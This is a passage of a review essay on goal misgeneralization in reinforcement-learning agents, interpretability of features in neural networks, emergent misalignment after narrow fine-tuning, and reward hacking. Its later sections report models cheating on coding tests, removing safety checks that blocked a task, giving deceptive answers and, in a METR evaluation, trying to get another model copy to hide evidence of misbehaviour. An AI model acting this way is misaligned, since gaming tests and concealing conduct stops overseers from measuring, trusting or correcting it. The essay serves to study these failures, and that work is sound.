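One of their examples shows why the distinction matters. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. In training, it sometimes had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. The researchers then substituted a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following and did far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe the penalties. When they instead turned its view upside down, it merely got stuck.

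In CoinRun, an agent that dies and one that runs past the coin both get no reward. When some outcomes are worse than getting no reward, an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one.

The two failures may also need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of its environment and a separate estimate of reward. A better model of the environment would normally reduce capability failures, but if the reward estimate is wrong, the better model also makes the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

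### What the networks represent

*Understanding RL Vision* examined a network trained on the original CoinRun and found features in a middle layer that the researchers labelled as a coin, a buzzsaw and a left-facing wall, among others. The network used coins and obstacles to estimate its chance of completing the level. In one case, the estimate rose from 95 to 98 percent because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. The shape was next to a wall, which may have contributed to the mistake, but a single case can't establish this.

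On ordinary levels, a coin in view nearly always means that the end wall is close, so analyzing those levels can't show how the network would respond to a coin elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues separated the effects of the coin and the wall in their own agent, which had an actor that chooses the next move and a critic that estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it.

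When the end wall was made permeable, the critic's value estimate peaked just before it, but the actor went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. So the actor had learned something like "move right" while the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned the intended goal.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which was trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the 5 by 5 area at the top right. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner diverged. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so it had not simply learned to go to the corner. Three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether it would reach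 the cheese.

About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese. When researchers replaced these channels' activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was in a different place, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Changing a single value out of 32,768 could send the agent towards a different part of the maze. Moving the real cheese steered the agent more effectively, so the network must also have tracked it in other ways.

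A post in TurnTrout's series *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (2023) describes adding a "top-right vector" to the network's activations to make the agent go to the top-right corner. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) also found a bias towards the top right in a maze network, along with features for walls and paths.

### When a proxy goal can form

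When the cheese is in the corner of a maze, an agent trying to reach the corner behaves the same as one trying to reach the cheese. The two behave differently when the cheese is elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) analyses how rare levels of this second kind must be in training for a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner, to persist after training.

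Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing mazes in training, and scale the total reward in each maze to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each distinguishing maze and nothing in the others, so its average reward is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$ and training accepts any policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, it can accept this policy. For example, if distinguishing mazes make up 1 percent of training, the agent loses at most 0.01 on average. If they make up 90 percent of the mazes it meets later, and it loses more than 0.5 in each distinguishing maze, its average loss exceeds 0.45.

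The result shows only that a proxy goal can survive. It does not consider which policies a network learns most easily, so it is consistent with the large improvement from placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level $\theta$ and what policy $\pi$ achieves:

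$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

An adversary looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can move the cheese away from the corner. In theory, a policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of minimising the worst-case regret also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward on any mix of the available levels. In grid-world experiments, regret-based methods produced proxy goals less often than training on randomly drawn levels, but did not always prevent them.

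The method requires levels in which the goals call for different behavior, and a reliable reward in those levels. Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without the reward. Their method, ACE, compared unrewarded images from 50 new CoinRun levels with the training data and produced two candidate goals, reaching the right end and getting the coin. After a person chose the coin, the agent trained further on levels with randomly placed coins and then got the coin in 71.70 percent of test levels, compared with 65.42 percent for an agent that pursued both candidates. ACE is proprietary, which makes the result hard to check, but it illustrates how little information may be missing, since one human choice between the two candidates was enough to identify the intended goal.

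### The coin and the apple

The CoinRun agent and CLIP both learned from data in which two cues usually agreed, and both followed the unintended cue when researchers separated them. The cues always agreed during the agent's training, but probably not in CLIP's training pictures.

The CoinRun agent fails more clearly than CLIP in one respect, because when it runs past the coin it gets no reward under the rule it was trained on. CLIP's answer may be right by the standard of its training, since captions often repeat words printed in the image.

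The cases also differ in whether the cues share a concept. The letters "iPod" and a photo of an iPod may activate the same concept in CLIP. The maze agent seems to represent the cheese separately from its tendency to go to the corner, and the two compete to determine its next move. A network can therefore learn a proxy goal without a shared concept, just as a classifier can learn to rely on a watermark without reading it. The agent's failure shows that a network can represent the intended object and still act on something else, but it is not direct evidence that shared concepts inherit errors.

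CLIP gives one wrong answer about the apple, but an agent with the wrong goal takes a series of actions that all follow from the same mistake. The CoinRun agent times jumps and avoids enemies throughout an unfamiliar level, and these learned skills help it get past the coin.

### A goal or a habit

Researchers disagree about whether such an agent really has a goal. For Shah and colleagues, it has one if people can describe its behaviour as performing some task well, even if it has no internal representation of the goal or desire to achieve it. They extend this to image classifiers and suggest that Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network had the goal of detecting the hospital. But a classifier doesn't take a series of actions, so calling its rule a goal adds little to calling it a shortcut.

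In another experiment, a language model received ten example dialogues in which it had to ask for two unknown values before solving an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" and then answered correctly. One could say the model had the goal of asking at least one question, but it may just have copied the pattern of the examples.

The CoinRun behaviour could be a habit too. An agent can be skilled at moving right and avoiding obstacles without representing a destination. The permeable wall supports this reading, because an agent heading for the wall should have stopped there. A better test would be a level where the agent has to go left first to reach the right end. An agent with only a habit of moving right would probably get stuck, while one trying to reach the end would go left.

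The maze agent's behavior is harder to explain as a habit, since every maze needs a different route. Changing one value inside the network could redirect the agent to a new place, which suggests that the rest of the network can find a route to whatever location that value marks. However, the agent sometimes didn't go to the new location, and edits were less effective for locations far from its usual path to the corner.

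The agent's attraction to cheese also depended on the straight-line distance, even when Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps. If the agent planned efficient routes, its behaviour should depend on the number of steps, not the straight-line distance through walls. The network therefore seems to combine flexible navigation with a habit-like response to nearby cheese, and neither "goal" nor "habit" describes all of its behaviour.

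## Test-gaming and shared abstract features in language models

Language models have internal features for abstract concepts, such as mistakes in computer code or a certain kind of fictional character. If training on one narrow task strengthens such a feature, the model's behaviour may also change in situations that never came up in training.

### One feature for a bridge, its name and its picture

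In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) looked for such features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic then offered to the public. They used sparse autoencoders, which Joseph and colleagues later applied to CLIP, to break the activity halfway through the model into features. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, but on average fewer than 300 were active at any point in a text.

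One feature responded strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also the most active feature, on average, for the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge too. The researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text, so the connection between the pictures and the name must come from Claude itself. When they fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge.

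Another feature responded to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in English directions. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs. Raising the feature's activation made Claude predict an error message for correct code, and lowering it on faulty code made Claude predict the output the code would have produced without the fault. The feature therefore affected what the model wrote. The researchers who found CLIP's finance neuron did not establish that the neuron affected the model's output in the dollar-sign attack.

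Names like "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" can mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the name describes only the feature's strongest responses, and that the feature is mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues also found that weaker activity was less specific, as with CLIP's Trump unit. They add that a deception feature does not mean that a model deceives anyone, since a model also needs to represent lies to understand a story about a liar.

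### The same feature in several languages

A word and its translation look different but stand for the same thing, a little like an object and its printed name. When Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time, and Claude answered in the language of the question. Larger models shared more of this processing between languages.

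Researchers have found similar sharing in open models. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B and Aya-3-8B have features for grammatical concepts that work across unrelated languages. According to *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), sharing develops even when no language dominates the training data. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated the opposites test on Llama 3.1 8B and found tens of units for the concepts, but hundreds for the language of the text.

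The units for language matter for the inheritance claim because they show that a trained network can share a concept between different inputs and still use separate information about their form. The model combines evidence from different languages into a shared concept of largeness, and it separately records which language the evidence came from. If it had kept only the shared concept, it could not have selected between French and Chinese for its answer.

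Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, found less sharing. They selected units that were active mainly for one language, then rewrote the texts in the Latin alphabet and selected units again. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of units, their overlap is

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

For languages that normally use another script, the overlap was typically below 0.3, although the words were the same. Overlap with the units for English was close to zero. Shuffling the words within sentences usually changed the selection much less. These units evidently depend on what the text looks like. But the method selects units that are active mainly for one language, so it would tend to leave out the units that the other studies found, such as one that responds to "small" in every language. Verma and colleagues conclude that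 script-specific units exist alongside language-neutral ones.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour broadly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer that contained a security weakness. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not mention the weakness.

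The fine-tuned model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to the summary of the results in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in one open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

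Training on programming answers does not by itself cause the problem, since two control datasets of such answers did not make the models broadly misaligned on the original tests. One dataset contained secure answers. The other contained the same insecure answers, but the users had asked for them for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class about security. The misalignment apparently depended on what the answers implied about whoever gave them.

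### Directions for a bad character

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and looked for its cause inside the model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They made datasets of bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. When a user needed money quickly, GPT-4o fine-tuned on the bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong advice, and correct advice had none.

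The researchers then compared the model's activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on text like that from which GPT-4o had originally learned. From these they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on 44 test questions, and changed the model's activity $h$ in one layer to

$$h'=h+\alpha d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that the autoencoder assigns to feature $i$. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the feature and a negative one pushes it away. Ten features had a particularly strong effect on misbehaviour. Pushing the original GPT-4o towards them made it misaligned, and pushing the fine-tuned models away from them reduced their misalignment. The researchers limited the push so that no more than 10 percent of the answers became incoherent.

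The most effective feature responded to toxic speech, usually by morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several other features responded to sarcasm. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. Imitating a character who gives bad advice makes the answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, so fine-tuning strengthens that imitation, including the character's other habits.

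Their reinforcement learning experiments support this account. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for giving wrong answers, and it became broadly misaligned. A reward is just a number and contains far less information than thousands of written examples, so the behaviour must have been easy to reach from what the model had already learned. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in some of the model's written reasoning.

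A little further training reversed most of the misalignment. About 120 examples of secure code lowered the misalignment score of the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code to 0.1 percent. A similar amount of correct health advice, though unrelated to code, lowered it to 0.5 percent. However, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so some of that tendency remained after most of the broader misalignment had gone.

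### Learning to cheat on coding tasks

Developers are unlikely to train a model on bad advice deliberately, but they do train models to write programs that pass automatic tests. A model can sometimes pass a test without solving the problem, and this reward hacking could also teach it something broader about how to behave.

Wang and colleagues examined a version of o3-mini trained with a grader that missed such cheating. By the end of training it cheated about 80 percent of the time, while a model trained with a stricter grader almost never did. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating. Both cheating models scored 0 percent on the main test of misalignment, but they became more deceptive in some ways. For example, they more often gave confident answers that would have required tools they did not have, and more often removed safety checks that blocked a task. The toxic persona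 feature was also more active in the cheating GPT-4o than in its control.

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) reports that learning to cheat on coding tasks did lead to emergent misalignment. The studies differ in their models, training and tests, so it is hard to tell why Wang and colleagues did not find this on their main test.

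Anthropic's researchers also tried stating in the training prompt that the cheating was allowed, a method called inoculation prompting. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this substantially reduced the misalignment, and Anthropic has used it in training its production models. The cheating itself can stay the same, but if the instructions permit it, a helpful model can do it too, so it no longer suggests a bad character.

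### How examples could favour a character

A small calculation shows how this might work. Suppose, as a simplification with invented numbers, that training shifts weight between characters according to how well each explains the examples. If character $k$ gives answer $a_n$ to question $q_n$ with probability $p(a_n\mid q_n,k)$, its new weight is

$$w_k'=\frac{w_k\prod_n p(a_n\mid q_n,k)}{\sum_j w_j\prod_n p(a_n\mid q_n,j)}.$$

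In a hypothetical example, a helpful character writes insecure code without being asked to with probability 0.01, while a character that is bad everywhere and one that is bad only when asked for code each do so with probability 0.5. In ordinary conversation, the character that is bad everywhere gives good answers with probability 0.01, and the other two do so with probability 0.5.

| Training examples | Helpful | Bad everywhere | Bad only with code |
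| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Two insecure programs | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Two insecure programs and two good conversations | 28% | 0.3% | 71% |

The two bad characters are equally likely to write the insecure programs, so the one that was more common to begin with gets most of the weight. The pictures of stars and moons had the same ambiguity, because both position and shape explained every example. If the users had asked for insecure code, the helpful character would also have written it with probability 0.5, and the weights would not have changed.

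The last row suggests a problem with repairs. Adding good conversations nearly eliminates the character that is bad everywhere, but it favours the one that is bad only with code, which a test of ordinary questions would not detect.

### Misbehaviour that returns with the right cue

Dubiński and colleagues found this problem in real models. They applied several repairs, confirmed that the models did well on the usual questions, and then asked the questions in a form that resembled the bad training data. For the insecure code, they added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned:

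| Model and training | Usual question | With a cue from training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | near 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

The first row covers one question, in which the user was bored on either a road trip or a fishing trip, and the other rows average over eight questions. Training on good conversations afterwards was the most successful repair, but the cue still made misaligned answers about ten times as frequent.

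Even 5 percent insecure code in the training mixture produced some misalignment when the coding cue was present. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the toxic persona feature became more active with only 5 percent bad data, while misalignment scores were still zero. They interpreted the rise as an early warning, but it could also mean that the model already misbehaved and the test questions lacked the cue to trigger it.

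The simple calculation predicts that a request for insecure code should prevent any change, yet GPT-4.1 still misbehaved when the evaluation prompt resembled the teaching requests. The calculation also doesn't explain why cues worked regardless of their meaning. Dubiński and colleagues added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every example in training data that would normally have taught GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler. Afterwards, most of the models rarely or never gave Hitler's name without the instruction and almost always gave it with the instruction. But many also gave it when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

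An instruction with the opposite meaning thus had much the same effect, apparently because it contained some of the same words. The models used a shortcut, relying on wording that had always accompanied the strange answers in training, even when the instruction meant the opposite. The results varied a lot between training runs, and another inoculation prompt produced much narrower triggers.

Inoculation may work better in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this by training GPT-4.1 on wrong answers it had written itself. The original inoculation prompt still triggered misaligned answers about 12 percent of the time, compared with about 22 percent when another model wrote the training answers. Prompts with a similar or opposite meaning no longer triggered any misaligned answers. Including written reasoning in the training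 data also helped.

### Objections to the persona account

Dubiński and colleagues found that many of their models behaved entirely differently depending on small details of the prompt, and they suggest that such models learn "conditional personas". They offer this as an objection to the view that fine-tuning replaces a good assistant with a bad one, which is how the account of Wang and colleagues is sometimes read. The two views are compatible if a cue in the prompt can activate the same feature that broader fine-tuning leaves active all the time. Dubiński and colleagues tested behaviour, so their results can't confirm that the cues activate this feature.

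Another explanation is that fine-tuning erodes the model's safety training and exposes bad behaviour that was already there. *Re-Emergent Misalignment: How Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in LLMs* takes this view. Wang and colleagues have evidence against it as a full explanation. They repeated their fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. This version had no such training to erode, yet it became broadly misaligned to about the same degree. Before the fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers in a few narrow areas, but not across the test questions in general.

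Erosion of safeguards may still explain other cases. Fine-tuning that same version on harmless answers written by people raised its misalignment score to as much as three times the original. The additional bad answers were mostly of kinds the model had already given, which looks more like a weakened safeguard than a new character.

It is also doubtful that there is one bad character. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate about facts, while steering it towards a feature for sarcasm and satire did reduce its accuracy. Fine-tuning on different datasets led to different combinations of misbehaviour, none of which matched the effect of any single feature. "A bad character" is therefore a loose name for a group of related features, just as a concept in CLIP may be spread over many units.

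The researchers selected features whose activity rose in misaligned models and that affected the misalignment score when changed, so it is less surprising that the toxic persona feature could perfectly separate the aligned from the misaligned models in the study. The interventions are stronger evidence, since they changed the behaviour of models trained on different kinds of bad advice. They show that these features can control the behaviour, but not that fine-tuning acts only through them.

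### How cheating affects a measurement

In June 2026, METR (2026) could not reliably measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model, because the model cheated on a set of software tasks. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It counts a solution as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids.

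GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had tested with the same standard setup. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

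METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives GPT-5.6 a result close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This estimate may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. Counting them as successes gives credit for finding a loophole instead of doing the work, and produces a figure far longer than the tasks in the test, none of which takes a person much more than a day. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmark results from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

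METR also reports that the model reasoned about the test environment. Incidents that OpenAI disclosed to METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR takes some reassurance from the fact that OpenAI noticed and reported such behaviour, but warns that a later model with fewer visible problems might only have become better at hiding them. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says that it did not change its conclusions as a result.)

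Cheating and concealment in the same model might suggest a shared feature for dishonesty. METR's evaluation mainly measured what the model could do and did not test for such features, so it can't establish this. Wang and colleagues came closer by finding a feature for deception and one for descriptions of crimes in their cheating GPT-4o. Raising either feature in the ordinary model increased several kinds of dishonest behaviour. Lowering them in a model that had learned to cheat would be more informative, because it would show whether the cheating and the other misbehaviour decreased together.

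### Cheating and the labelled apple

In CLIP, the word "iPod" can activate many of the same features as a photograph of an iPod, so the model can classify an object labeled with the word as an iPod. Training GPT-4o on bad advice about cars strengthens a feature that also affects its advice about money, and the model suggests robbing a bank. Both errors spread through features that the cases share, and people can use the meaning of the words or advice to roughly guess where the errors will spread.

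The experiments by Dubiński and colleagues most closely resemble typographic attacks, because a detail of the input triggers the error each time, as the note on the apple does. Emergent misalignment without a trigger is a different kind of failure. Fine-tuning has changed the model's behaviour in general, so removing or covering one detail of the input would not prevent it.

The models also differ in the information they receive about the task. CLIP's image encoder receives no instruction to name the fruit, so it cannot represent that the label is the wrong cue. A language model does receive instructions, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that it can also reason about how others evaluate it. When a model tries to hide its cheating, it most likely represents the cheating as something its users would object to. Some cheating may still come from misreading a vague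 task, and METR notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often cheating happens.

Better understanding would therefore help CLIP more than it would help a model that cheats. If CLIP could tell a note from the object beneath it, it could classify the apple correctly. A language model that understands a test better may find more ways around it, much as the CoinRun agent's skill at jumping took it past the coin. The language model needs an incentive to do the task as intended, which depends on whether the grader catches cheating during training.
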